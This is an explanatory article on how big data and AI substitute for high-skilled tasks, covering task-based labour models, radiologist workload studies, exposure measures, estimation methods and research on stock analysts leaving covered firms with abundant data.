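# Big data and digital technology as substitutes for high-skilled work, and whether displaced workers move to new skills

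## Tasks, skills and what data technology can replace

Big data and digital technology substitute for high-skilled work when software performs tasks that employers once gave only to people with a degree or long specialised training. These tasks include forecasting a company's earnings, judging whether a borrower will repay, translating a contract and writing program code. Big data means data sets so large or varied that people need software to extract what is useful from them. Economists who study the effect on employment usually examine the separate tasks in a job rather than ask whether a machine can replace a whole profession. They find out which tasks the technology can do, then track what happens to the workers and their employers.

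A task is a unit of work that produces output. A skill is a worker's ability to perform certain tasks, which comes from education or practice. *What is the Price of a Skill?* (Stephany and Teutloff, 2023) treats tasks as part of a job and skills as belonging to the worker. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If software takes over one of them, the worker still has the skill to do it, but fewer employers will pay for that skill.

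### One job in six tasks

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, are a convenient example because researchers have timed them at work. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages two timing studies and estimates how much time AI could save on each task within five years.

| Task | Share of working time | Saving assumed from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out and interpreting scans | 66.7% | 20% of interpretation time from drafted reports; no human reading for 50% of mammograms and 40% of X-rays |
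| Choosing how to take a scan | 5.5% | 60% |
| Talking with technologists and nurses | 3.9% | 30% |
| Talking with other radiologists | 3.7% | None |
| Talking with referring doctors | 3.3% | 30% from summaries of patients' records, and 30% of the rest from automatic alerts |
| Talking with patients | 0.2% | 30% |

Breaks, queries about orders and miscellaneous work fill the remaining sixth of the day. These shares are rough estimates. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals where radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz's larger figure also includes time spent on procedures, and one of the two timing studies behind it followed a single doctor in specialist training.

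Economists call two tasks complementary when one gains value as technology makes the other cheaper. If software reads scans faster, doctors order more of them, and someone has to discuss more findings with those doctors and their patients. Technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. For example, Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that radiologists must find the rare errors among AI decisions that are nearly all correct.

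### Why economists expected computers to help educated workers

For years the standard account of how computers affect jobs came from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with bookkeeping calculations or monitoring the temperature of a steel line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to write it down. Examples include persuading a client and solving an unfamiliar problem, but also driving through city traffic. They argued that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in nonroutine ones.

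Their model expresses this as Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. The model adds R and C, so a computer can replace a routine worker one for one. It multiplies the routine and nonroutine terms, so cheap and plentiful routine work makes each hour of nonroutine work worth more.

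When the price of computing falls, the routine wage falls with it, since no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. For every 1% fall in the price of computing, the nonroutine wage rises relative to the routine wage by 1/β per cent, or 2% if β is one half. Workers who are nearly as good at nonroutine tasks as at routine ones switch to nonroutine work. Educated workers gained most because they already had an advantage in nonroutine tasks.

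The American data fitted fairly well. Autor and colleagues ranked jobs by their task content in 1960 and tracked the average worker's position in that ranking. Between 1970 and 1998, that position fell by 8.7 percentile points for routine cognitive work and rose by 6.8 for analytic work and 11.5 for interactive work, such as managing people. Industries with more routine work in 1960 also adopted computers faster, although routine work explained only about a tenth of the variation across 140 industries. Autor and colleagues estimated that the shift in tasks could account for 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

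### What prediction from data changed

In this account, educated workers were protected because automating a task required someone to write down its rules. Autor and colleagues noted in 2003 that software that learns patterns from examples had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

With machine learning, developers no longer need to write the rules a program follows. They supply past cases with their outcomes, and the software fits its own rule for predicting the outcome of the next case. IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?* reports that in a standard image recognition test, the best programs had passed the human score of 94.9% by 2017 and reached 98.8% by January 2021, while the cost of training one fell from $1,100 to $7.

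Software can learn a task that is nonroutine in the old sense, meaning that no expert can spell out how it is done, if enough records exist of earlier cases and how they turned out. Hospitals hold scans with confirmed diagnoses, and banks hold loan files with repayment histories. Much professional judgement is prediction of this kind, and a program can learn it from the recorded outcomes even when people need years of study.

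Lu (2019), in *Technology and Employment*, concluded that computers still complement some of highly skilled workers' tasks but now substitute for others, and that this has slowed the growth in demand for these workers. Older wage models excluded that possibility because they were built on the assumption that every technology makes some kind of worker or machine more productive. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at Work*, separate four kinds of change: technology can make workers better at tasks they already do, make machines better at theirs, move tasks from workers to machines, or create new tasks. Each affects demand for labour differently, and one product may cause several of these changes at once.

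### Losing a task and losing a job

Displacement can mean the loss of a task or the loss of a job, and the two often differ widely in scale. Norway's breast-screening programme has two radiologists read every mammogram. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated the effect of replacing one of them with AI. Half of the reading would disappear, but this reading takes only 9% of the radiologists' total workload at the country's breast centres, so the overall saving would be 4.5%, or about 3.3 full-time posts out of 70.7. If the change also raised the share of women called back for further examination from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra appointments would take up 4.6 posts, more than the saving.

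Forecasts that ignore the distinction between jobs and tasks can be badly wrong. IZA World of Labor describes a well-known estimate, based on scoring each job as a whole, that nearly half of all jobs were at high risk of automation. When researchers scored the tasks within each job instead, the figure fell to between 5% and 10%.

The easiest option for a worker who loses a task is to shift time to other tasks in the same job. For example, a radiologist who reads fewer normal X-rays can spend longer on difficult cases.

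The worker may instead learn a new skill and stay in the occupation, as radiologists have done before. Wu (2026) recalls in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that when CT and MRI arrived, radiologists had to learn to read cross-sectional images, and some of their skill in interpreting conventional X-rays became less important. But with AI, Wu adds, a doctor cannot safely hand a task to a machine without knowing the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Doctors may therefore still need to be taught the old skill after a machine takes over the task.

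Changing occupation is harder. People usually add to the skills they have rather than start afresh, and in research that Stephany and Teutloff review, workers move more often between occupations that need similar skills. A loan officer, for example, can move more easily into other work with borrowers than into software engineering.

Displaced workers may also leave paid work, temporarily or permanently. According to IZA World of Labor, older workers and those who cannot borrow to pay for training have the most trouble finding work in another industry.

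An occupation can shrink by a tenth because employers dismiss people, because staff move to better jobs, or because firms stop hiring beginners while existing staff stay. Employment totals are the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires records that follow individuals.

### Net labour demand

Net labour demand is the change in demand for labour after counting both lost and newly created work. *Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) divides this change into three effects. First, technology replaces some labour. Second, it directly creates work for people who build, run and maintain the systems, and for people whose remaining tasks have become more productive. Third, it raises real incomes through lower prices and higher earnings, and people spend the extra income on other things that take labour to produce.

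Suppose banks cut 1,000 loan-officer jobs, software suppliers hire 300 people, and cheaper credit lets other businesses hire 800. The economy has gained 100 jobs overall, but a researcher with data only from the banks would see only the loss. The loan officers may still be worse off, since the new jobs may be in another city and need skills they lack.

Hötte and colleagues reviewed 127 studies published between 1988 and 2021 and found more support for the two job-creating effects than for replacement. Computers and communications technology had mostly favoured high-skilled workers. The review is only partly reassuring because it counts studies rather than jobs and ends before generative AI (models that produce text, code or images on request) came into wide use in late 2022.

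Demand can also grow within the occupation. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but Mousa reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Mousa treats hospitals' earlier switch from film to digital images as a guide. When they made the switch, productivity at one Vancouver hospital rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT, yet no radiologists lost their jobs. Across the United States, scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

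Langlotz expects the same again, with AI cutting radiologists' hours by a possible 33% in five years (range 14% to 49%) and growth in scanning more than making up for it. But a 33% cut leaves total hours unchanged only if the number of scans rises by about half. The volume of cross-sectional scans nearly doubled over the past decade. At that rate, it would grow by roughly 40% in five years, and total hours would fall by about 5%. Langlotz considers 33% the upper end of what is likely, because not every hospital will adopt every tool, and most areas are already short of radiologists.

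Three questions therefore need separate answers in each such case: which tasks the technology took over, what the affected workers did next, and what happened to total demand for their labour.

### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers usually start with O*NET, the US database of occupations, to find out which jobs a technology might affect. O*NET's *Financial and Investment Analysts* lists 26 tasks, from drawing charts with spreadsheets to maintaining relationships with clients. Human graders or an AI model then judge how far the technology could perform or speed up each task, which produces an exposure score. *GPTs are GPTs*, a widely used set of scores from OpenAI, grades a radiologist's task of writing interpretive reports "E2", according to Singulariki's *Prepare comprehensive interpretive reports of findings*. This grade means that a language model could help once someone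 has built suitable software around it. Other measures count how often people actually use AI for a task.

An occupation's mean exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. The mean doesn't show how exposure is spread across tasks. Suppose two jobs each have five equally important tasks, and every task in the first scores 0.4, while two tasks in the second score 1 and three score 0. Both jobs have a mean of 0.4, but the second has a much higher exposure concentration, and its workers can turn to the three unexposed tasks. Neither measure shows whether the software will replace workers or help them, and both are calculated as if everyone in an occupation did the same work.

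Measuring how the technology actually affected employment is harder, because nobody can observe the same workers without it. Autor and colleagues described the ideal experiment as two identical economies that do not trade, with the price of computing collapsing in only one of them. Researchers use two imperfect substitutes for that experiment.

The simpler method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. Suppose employment among translators falls from 100 to 90 after a new program appears, while employment among comparable writers unaffected by the program rises from 100 to 105. If translator employment would otherwise have also risen by 5, the program reduced it by 15, not just the observed 10. The estimate depends on that assumption, so researchers usually check whether employment in the two groups moved together beforehand. The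 comparison also fails if displaced translators take up writing, because the technology has then affected both groups.

Often no such clean comparison exists, since firms choose whether to adopt a technology. A bank that buys credit-scoring software may have been expanding or cutting costs anyway. Researchers then look for an instrumental variable, an accidental difference between firms that makes some more likely to adopt the technology and affects their workers in no other way. Suppose one supplier of banking systems releases its scoring program a year before its rivals. If its customers are 20 percentage points more likely than other banks to use such software, and employ 2% fewer loan officers, the estimated effect of adoption is a 10% fall in loan officers (2% divided by 0.2). The estimate is wrong if the supplier's customers differed from other banks for some other reason, such as size.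 Even if it is right, it applies only to banks that adopted because of the early release. Banks that would have bought the software anyway may have treated their staff differently.

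## How automating part of a skilled job changes demand for it

When software takes over part of a skilled job, employers need fewer hours of skilled labour for that part. But their costs also fall, so they may sell more, and their staff have more time for the rest of the job. Demand for the occupation can rise or fall, depending on which effects are larger.

### Displacement, productivity and ripple effects

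*Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models an economy in which machines compete with high-skilled and low-skilled workers for tasks. In high-skill automation, machines take over tasks that high-skilled workers used to do.

Suppose a program learns to draft the standard contracts that lawyers used to write. Lawyers have fewer tasks and their wage falls, which is the displacement effect. Some of them look for work that paralegals used to do, such as checking documents. This tends to lower paralegals' pay too, although no machine has taken over their tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a ripple effect. Contracts also become cheaper, so clients buy more of them and have money left for other things. This productivity effect raises demand for every kind of labour and for machines.

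The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the program is than a lawyer. If a contract that cost $500 now costs $490, lawyers lose $500 of work and clients save only $10 to spend elsewhere. If it costs $20, clients save $480. A technology that is slightly cheaper than workers can therefore be worse for them than one that is much cheaper.

At first, machines are scarce, and their owners keep part of the gain from automation as higher returns. Those returns attract investment until the interest rate is back at its old level. By then more of the gain has gone to workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the productivity effect dominates in the long run. They also find that high-skill automation narrows the wage gap between high- and low-skilled workers, while low-skill automation widens it. Even when the gap narrows, the ripple effect may have lowered low-skilled workers' pay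 too.

*Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026) lets both the complexity of tasks and the skill of workers vary continuously, rather than dividing workers into two skill groups. In its model, machines take over the middle of the range first if low-skilled workers are cheap and machines are expensive to use for the simplest tasks. Better machines then push employment and wages towards both ends of the skill range, and the premium for skill can rise at one stage and fall at another. Whether automation narrows inequality therefore depends on where in the range it starts.

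### From tasks to an occupation's employment

These models assign tasks to groups of workers, but an accountant or lawyer does many different tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) models workers who choose how to divide their time between the tasks of their occupation. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) simplifies that model and applies it to American census data going back to 1850.

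In the model, each task combines labour with capital made for that task, such as a program that files expense reports. An innovation lowers the price of the capital for task j by εⱼ, so an ε of 0.1 means a fall of about 10%. Tasks make up an occupation's output, occupations make up an industry's output, and industries make up the economy.

At each level, the elasticity of substitution measures how readily people switch between inputs when prices change. If it is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of one input raises its use relative to the other by 2%. The table gives the quantities in the model and the values that Schmidt and colleagues chose for their forecast about AI.

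| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ν | How easily capital replaces labour within a task | 4.63 |
| ψ | How easily one task replaces another within an occupation | 0.5 |
| χ | How easily buyers switch between occupations' services | 1.34 |
| θ | How easily buyers switch between industries' products | 1.34 |
| ζ | How strongly the number of workers in an occupation responds to its pay | 0.42 |
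| β | How difficult it is to shift time between tasks, from 0 (easy) to 1 (impossible) | 0.5 |
| s | Capital's share of costs | 0.4 |

If a technology lowers the price of capital by the same 10% for every task an accountant does, audits become 4% cheaper, because capital makes up 40% of their cost. With χ at 1.34, clients then buy about 5.4% more audits. But employers also switch from accountants to software, and with ν at 4.63, they use about 18.5% less labour per audit. At unchanged wages, demand for accountants falls by about 13%.

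Automation therefore reduces demand for an occupation's workers if ν is larger than χ, meaning that capital replaces labour more easily than buyers switch between occupations' services, and increases it if ν is smaller. If ν were only 1, labour per audit would fall by 4% but sales would still rise by 5.4%, so employers would want more accountants.

Part of a fall in demand shows up as lower pay rather than fewer jobs. The percentage change in pay is η_m times the average improvement m, where

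η_m = −s(ν − χ) / (ζ + νs + χ(1 − s))

The values in the table give an η_m of about −0.43, so the 10% fall in the price of capital lowers accountants' pay by 4.3%. The elasticity of employment with respect to pay is 0.42, so employment falls by 1.8%. Pay falls more than employment because few accountants leave when their pay drops.

A technology that automates only some of an accountant's tasks also lowers the pay per unit of work for those tasks relative to the others, so the accountant moves time to the better-paid tasks. In the model, the logarithm of earnings is roughly the average of the logarithms of the task pay rates plus their variance divided by 2β. Uneven pay rates therefore help workers who can choose how to spend their time. Part of the gain is arithmetical and would occur even if the timetable were fixed, because better-paid tasks count for more in total earnings.

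How far the pay rates spread depends on how unevenly the technology improved the tasks. Each task's pay rate moves away from the average by η_c times the difference between its own improvement and the average improvement, where

η_c = −sβ(ν − ψ) / (1 − β + β(νs + ψ(1 − s)))

Multiplying both changes in earnings by ζ turns them into changes in employment. If aⱼ is the importance of task j, with all the weights adding up to 1, the result is:

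- Mean exposure: m = Σ aⱼεⱼ
- Exposure concentration: C = Σ aⱼ(εⱼ − m)²
- Change in log employment ≈ ζη_m·m + (ζ/2β)η_c²·C + industry spillovers + economy-wide effects

Exposure concentration is the variance of the improvements, so the term that contains it can never be negative.

Industry spillovers are changes in demand for everyone who works in an industry, whether or not the technology affects their own tasks. For example, cheaper audits may bring in new clients, so accountancy firms need more receptionists. The first part of this term is growth in demand for the industry's products, which may come from firms introducing new ones. The second is the industry's productivity growth multiplied by ζη_z, where η_z = (θ − χ) / (ζ + νs + χ(1 − s)). Productivity growth raises employment in the industry if buyers switch between industries more easily than between occupations. If θ equals χ, as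 in the table, the second part is zero.

### A job with ten tasks

In an occupation with ten equally important tasks, one technology might improve every task by 0.1, while another improves a single task by 1.0 and leaves the other nine unchanged. Mean exposure is 0.1 in both cases, but concentration is zero in the first and 0.09 in the second (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²).

The bottom two rows of the table show the change in employment, excluding spillovers. One row uses round coefficients chosen for illustration, −0.5 on the mean and +1.0 on concentration. The other uses coefficients of about −0.18 and +0.12, which follow from Schmidt and colleagues' values.

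| | Every task improves by 0.1 | One task improves by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exposure concentration | 0 | 0.09 |
| Employment, illustrative coefficients | −5% | +4% |
| Employment, calibrated coefficients | −1.8% | −0.8% |

With the illustrative coefficients, fully automating one task makes employers want more people in the occupation instead of fewer. Concentrating automation in one task removes more than half of the loss with the calibrated coefficients, but demand still falls. So in this model, partial automation does not always benefit a profession.

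A larger improvement in the one task would help, because the mean grows in proportion to the improvement while concentration grows with its square. With the calibrated numbers, the two terms cancel once the capital for that task is about 82% cheaper. This figure is rough because the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

### Two centuries of patents

To test the model, Schmidt and colleagues needed to know which tasks people did in the past and which inventions affected those tasks. No official descriptions of American occupations exist from before 1939, so they had a language model with web search list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about fourteen per occupation. They compared these task descriptions with summaries of patents, and counted a task as exposed to a patent if the two texts were more alike than 95% of all pairs.

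Schmidt and colleagues found both effects that the model implies. Employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over the next decade in occupations whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher. At the same mean exposure, employment grew 6 to 7 points more in occupations whose concentration was one standard deviation higher. This offset matters because heavily exposed occupations usually have concentrated exposure as well. When they left concentration out, higher mean exposure was associated with only 6 to 7 points less growth.

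Inventors may aim at occupations where labour is already scarce, which would distort these estimates. Schmidt and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, predicting patents in each field from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. For example, advances in information storage led to new computing patents in the 1980s and 1990s but probably had nothing to do with a shortage of accountants. The estimates hardly changed. However, they were close to zero for 1880–1920, when census definitions of occupations were also least consistent.

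Exposure explains only roughly 2% to 5% of the variation in occupations' growth over a decade, once common changes in each decade are removed. The effect of concentration is less certain than the effect of the mean. When Schmidt and colleagues controlled for the share of manual and cognitive tasks in each occupation, the estimate for concentration fell sharply and became imprecise.

Christina Patterson raised a further problem in a comment published with the paper. She used the language model to list the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s and got twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most of these are parts of one task, connecting calls. The automatic exchange eliminated that task, but in the data it would appear to affect many tasks. High concentration might then mean only that a technology affected minor tasks but not the main one. Employment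 in such occupations would hold up even if workers didn't shift time between tasks.

In the model, an analyst who loses a central task can turn to the others, but under Patterson's alternative the analyst loses the job. Schmidt and colleagues replied that an important task automatically gets more weight when it is split into many pieces, and that they had found similar results elsewhere using task weights from O*NET. This reply helps justify the measure of mean exposure, but it does not show that workers shifted their time to other tasks.

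### When technology turned against cognitive tasks

The patent data also show that occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology gained employment between 1910 and 1970 but lost it between 1960 and 2020. The later effect was about half as large as the effect for manual tasks, whose exposure was associated with falling employment in both periods. Exposure of interpersonal tasks, such as dealing with clients, had no clear effect in either period.

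An early patent for a calculating machine closely matches accountants' task of preparing financial statements, and such a machine plausibly made accountants more useful. A late twentieth-century patent for a system that allocates money between accounts also matches accountants' work, but Schmidt and colleagues class it among inventions that save white-collar labour.

Technology as a whole still favoured educated workers. Between 1910 and 2020, according to these estimates, it raised demand for the most educated fifth of occupations by 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the least educated fifth, about a third of the actual difference in employment growth. For 1980–2020 the figure was 0.9 points. Schmidt and colleagues suggest it fell because computers had begun to replace some cognitive work.

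Employment fell most among older workers. When an occupation's mean exposure was one standard deviation higher, the number of its workers aged 46 to 65 fell by about an extra 11% over the next decade as that group aged. The extra fall was about 7% for those aged 26 to 45 and indistinguishable from zero for those aged 16 to 25. Schmidt and colleagues think that older workers' skills were tied to the technology being replaced, and that some of these workers left employment altogether. If the difficulty of switching occupations were the main obstacle, older workers should have been more likely than younger ones to stay in their occupations.

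### The missing intercept

All these estimates compare occupations with one another. The regressions give each period its own baseline, which absorbs any change common to every occupation. If a new technology cuts employment among accountants by 10% and leaves nurses unaffected, the estimated effect is the difference, −10 percentage points. If the technology also makes everyone richer, so that employment instead rises by 5% among accountants and 15% among nurses, the estimate is still −10 points.

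A regression that compares occupations by their exposure to automation estimates how demand for the exposed ones changed relative to the rest. It doesn't identify the change common to all occupations, so it can't show whether total demand for labour rose or fell. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. The common change includes the economy-wide part of the productivity effect, so overall employment could still have risen even if the estimate for exposed occupations is large and negative.

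Industry data capture part of the effect. In industries where patenting grew one standard deviation faster, employment grew by 8 to 11 percentage points more over a decade, whatever the occupation. But as Patterson pointed out, this figure mixes different kinds of invention. Telephone patents, for example, include both long-distance repeaters, which widened the market for calls without automating anyone's task, and the automatic exchange, which made operators unnecessary.

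When economists discussed the paper at Brookings, Adrien Auclert suggested adding assumptions about how labour supply responds, so that the model could produce a total. David Romer suggested starting with the simplest one, that employers can hire any number of people at the going wage. The total would then come partly from the assumption rather than from the data.

### What the model predicts for AI

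To predict the effect of AI, Schmidt and colleagues assumed that it can do every cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn. They treated cognitive tasks that take one to five years to learn as half exposed and those that take longer as not exposed. They also assumed that AI would become 14% cheaper each year for a decade, the same annual rate as computers between 1984 and 2015.

Under these assumptions, demand for the most educated fifth of occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated fifth, or about 6% over ten years. This reverses the twentieth-century pattern. The fall is largest for occupations with average education. Compared with production, transport and construction jobs, demand falls each year by 0.85% for clerks and technicians, 0.59% for managers and 0.29% for sales staff and professionals. Relative demand also falls for occupations with many women,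 mainly because so many women do clerical work.

The direction of this result depends largely on the assumption that AI replaces cognitive work but not manual work. In another published comment, William Kerr agreed with the forecast for AI in isolation, but wrote that the outcome becomes unpredictable once AI is combined with robots. The model also leaves out new tasks. Its value for ν comes from the effects of patents since 1910, so it assumes that AI will replace office workers as readily as past machines replaced mostly manual workers. The five-year limit is also doubtful, because AI already does some work that takes people more than five years to learn.

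The size of the effect depends on which tasks count as exposed. With the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, the relative decline for the most educated occupations nearly doubles, to 1.21% a year. Data on what people use AI for do not yet settle which tasks should count. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey with measures based on chats with Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. No two of the four measures had a correlation above 0.4. One reason is that the software that sorts chats into tasks usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it puts too many chats under a few generic tasks.

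### Expert tasks and inexpert tasks

David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the difficulty of the automated tasks also affects pay and employment. If software fills in a tax adviser's forms and leaves only disputes with the tax office, people who could manage the forms but not the disputes no longer qualify for the job. Employment may fall while pay rises, because the remaining work needs more expertise. If software took over the disputes instead, more people could do the job, and pay would fall while employment could grow.

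In this account, automation changes who can do the job, so it works like a shift in labour supply. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, automation shifts demand instead, and pay and employment move in the same direction. Employment figures alone are not enough to tell the two apart. A profession that shrinks by a tenth may have become less valuable to employers, or it may have become harder to enter and better paid. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) reports that Autor and Thompson used their model to explain why routine occupations often lost workers while their wages rose.

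### Winners and losers in the same occupation

An occupation's average pay can also hide large differences between its workers. In Freund and Mann's model, each worker has a separate skill level for each task. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend proportionately more time on the others, and their pay depends more on how good they are at those.

Two hypothetical lawyers each spend half their time processing documents, 30% with clients and 20% in court. As a simplification, assume their pay depends on their skill averaged over working time. The first lawyer scores 10 at documents and 5 at the other two tasks, an average of 7.5. The second scores 10 with clients and 5 at the other two, an average of 6.5. Software then takes over the documents, so both lawyers spend 60% of their time with clients and 40% in court. Although both keep their jobs and neither learns anything new, the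 first lawyer's average drops to 5 and the second's rises to 8.

People tend to choose occupations that suit their skills, so the workers who are best at the automated task are often already in the job. To estimate how much this matters, Freund and Mann needed to know how skills vary between people. No survey records this directly, so they inferred it from wages and job changes in a long-running American survey. Suppose software engineers only write code, while economists write both code and text. If someone has worked in both jobs, researchers can infer their coding skill from their pay as an engineer, then use that and their pay as an economist to infer their writing skill.

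Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks from O*NET into 38 types. A single type took up more than half of working time in only 2% of occupations, so most workers have other tasks to turn to. They then simulated what happens when language models automate the most exposed tasks, which mainly involve processing information.

In office and administrative jobs, workers who were best at processing information left for other occupations and lost pay. Colleagues who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved into these jobs from outside. They were good at customer service or coordination, but their weakness at processing information had kept them out. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, largely because different people were doing the work.

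This simulation holds the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate the effect of changing tasks, so it cannot show whether total employment rises. But it does show why a stable or rising average wage in a profession exposed to automation is weak evidence that its original members have done well.

Records that follow individuals suggest that occupational decline causes moderate losses on average. In his comment, Kerr cited Swedish research by Per-Anders Edin and colleagues covering 1986 to 2013. Workers who started in occupations that later shrank by at least a quarter earned about 5% less over the period than similar workers in other occupations, and spent about 2% less time in work. Those who were already among the lowest paid in their occupation earned about 10% less.

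### Bresnahan's objection

Timothy Bresnahan doubts that AI is best understood as replacing workers task by task. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), he examined the AI systems that already brought in hundreds of billions of dollars. Most either matched consumers with products or provided user interfaces. In his view, firms were using more or better capital in tasks that machines already did (capital deepening), and the systems did not replace human work in any task. For example, a learning algorithm that recommends products in an online shop usually replaces an older program rather than a sales assistant.

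Bresnahan accepts that AI affects employment, but argues that substitution happens between whole systems of production. For example, an online shop competes with a chain of physical shops even if none of its programs does exactly what a shop assistant did. He expects production to depend gradually more on capital and educated workers, and less on labour in general, as happened with earlier computers. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he adds that the early uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that AI would need further innovations before it could spread across the economy. GPT here stands for general-purpose technology, such as electricity.

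The employment equation can account for his examples. If AI improves only tasks that people never did, mean exposure and concentration are both zero, and any effect on employment comes through the industry or the wider economy. So the disagreement is over the empirical question of how often AI takes over tasks that people do.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues studied nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 onward. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI began to advertise for AI specialists. As they did so, they hired fewer people for other positions and changed the skills they asked for in the remaining advertisements. These changes are hard to explain if AI merely replaced older software. But the effect could be detected only in individual workplaces, not across whole occupations or industries, which fits Bresnahan's view that early uses of AI were narrow.

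Generative AI has weakened the objection, because people now use it directly for writing, programming and other tasks that employers used to pay people to do. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that firms are replacing labour with AI at 4–5% of the cost. It also says that total demand for labour could still rise, for example if firms need more people to install and maintain AI systems.

Bresnahan's point about whole systems still stands, and Kerr's example of coal miners illustrates it. Better solar panels and batteries reduce demand for miners without performing any of their tasks, so a measure that compares inventions with those tasks would miss the main threat to miners' jobs. A professional's work can disappear in the same way if clients stop needing the service before any program can perform it.

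## Stock analysts facing abundant data

Stock analysts publish forecasts under their own names every quarter, so researchers can see which companies each analyst follows, how accurate the forecasts are and when the analyst stops making them. Grennan and Michaely's *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work* uses these records to follow 5,938 analysts at American brokerages from 2010 to 2016, when investors were starting to extract predictions from social media posts, satellite images and other new data. Analysts who covered companies with abundant data left the profession more often, and the relative increase in departures was largest among the most accurate forecasters.

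### Forecasting and the rest of the job

A brokerage analyst covers a group of companies, usually in one industry. For each company, the analyst builds a financial model, forecasts earnings and recommends that clients buy, hold or sell the shares. Much of the remaining work involves people. Analysts talk to a company's managers, customers and suppliers, and question the managers on earnings calls, the conference calls that follow quarterly results. They also brief the brokerage's sales staff and explain their views to clients.

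Stock analysts' clients are mostly investment funds, which pay for research indirectly through commissions on the share trades they place with the brokerage. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks them what they value in an analyst. Industry knowledge, integrity, responsiveness and access to management rank near the top, while earnings forecasts and stock selection come last.

Software can now do part of an analyst's work. TipRanks, a company that sells tools to investors, combines eight kinds of data into a score that predicts whether a share will beat the market, with no human involved. In slides from 2022, Grennan and Michaely say AI could process new kinds of data for short-term predictions, update valuation models and write reports. They thought AI could not give economic reasons for its predictions, judge long-term trends, explain findings to clients or gather soft information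 (impressions and context from personal contact).

In interviews, analysts said that AI predicted well for the largest companies, where everyone has the same few well-established figures, but worse for small and medium-sized companies, where analysts have to gather the useful information themselves. One widely used exposure score rated the occupation only slightly above average for replacement by machine learning, but a single score for the whole occupation cannot show how exposure differs between stocks.

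### Posts and headlines

Grennan and Michaely used the number of social media posts about each company as a proxy for how much AI investors apply to its stock, which nobody records. These posts are among the raw material for the TipRanks score. Apple, Facebook and Tesla had about 100 times as many posts as Starbucks or Coca-Cola. A stock counts as data-rich if it was in the top 25% by number of posts. An analyst's exposure is the share of the stocks they cover that are data-rich. The average analyst covered 8.5 stocks, of which 2.0 were data-rich.

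Abundant data can hurt even an analyst who never reads social media. Suppose an analyst learns from shop managers that a new product is selling badly. If customers have already complained online and software has detected the complaints, funds will have sold the shares before the analyst's report comes out. The software competes with the report without producing a report itself, much as Bresnahan's online shop competes with a physical shop.

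But posts about a company reflect its fame as well as how much data is available about it. Analysts who cover famous companies may meet more executives and get more job offers, so they might leave more often even if no investor used AI.

The paper discloses on its first page that Michaely also owns shares in TipRanks, which supplied the data, and sits on its board. TipRanks sells a substitute for analysts' advice, so a measure from another source is a useful check. Grennan and Michaely tried the number of company filings that automated programs download from the US securities regulator. This measure also predicts more exits, though less consistently.

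To separate the effect of data from that of fame, they used an instrumental variable: whether a company's headlines in the newspaper *USA Today* were shorter than the median. Editors must fit headlines into the space that advertisements leave, and short headlines attract more clicks and posts. In September 2016, for example, newspapers covered the same scandal at the bank Wells Fargo under headlines of 27 to 111 characters. If headline length is random, a company with short headlines gets extra posts for reasons unrelated to its analysts.

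There are reasons to doubt this. Grennan and Michaely write that important company news does not affect headline length, but their own estimates show that headlines are about 0.7 characters shorter around earnings announcements, a gap too consistent to be chance. The gap is small compared with the usual spread of 15 characters, but earnings news affects analysts' work directly. A catchy headline might also prompt clients to call an analyst, which would affect the analyst's job without any extra posts.

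The instrument may not remove the effect of fame either. The sample has more than 3,000 companies in a typical quarter, many of which must rarely appear in a national newspaper. If companies with no headline are counted as lacking a short headline, the instrument partly separates famous companies from obscure ones. The estimates for individual stocks adjust for company size and news. The estimates for exits adjust for the analyst's workload, experience, reputation and industry, but not for the size of the companies the analyst covers.

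Grennan and Michaely tested the instrument on the smallest 10% of companies, where short headlines do not generate extra posts. If headlines affected analysts in some other way, the effect should have appeared there. They found none, but the margin of error was so wide that they could have missed an effect as large as the one among other companies.

### Who left

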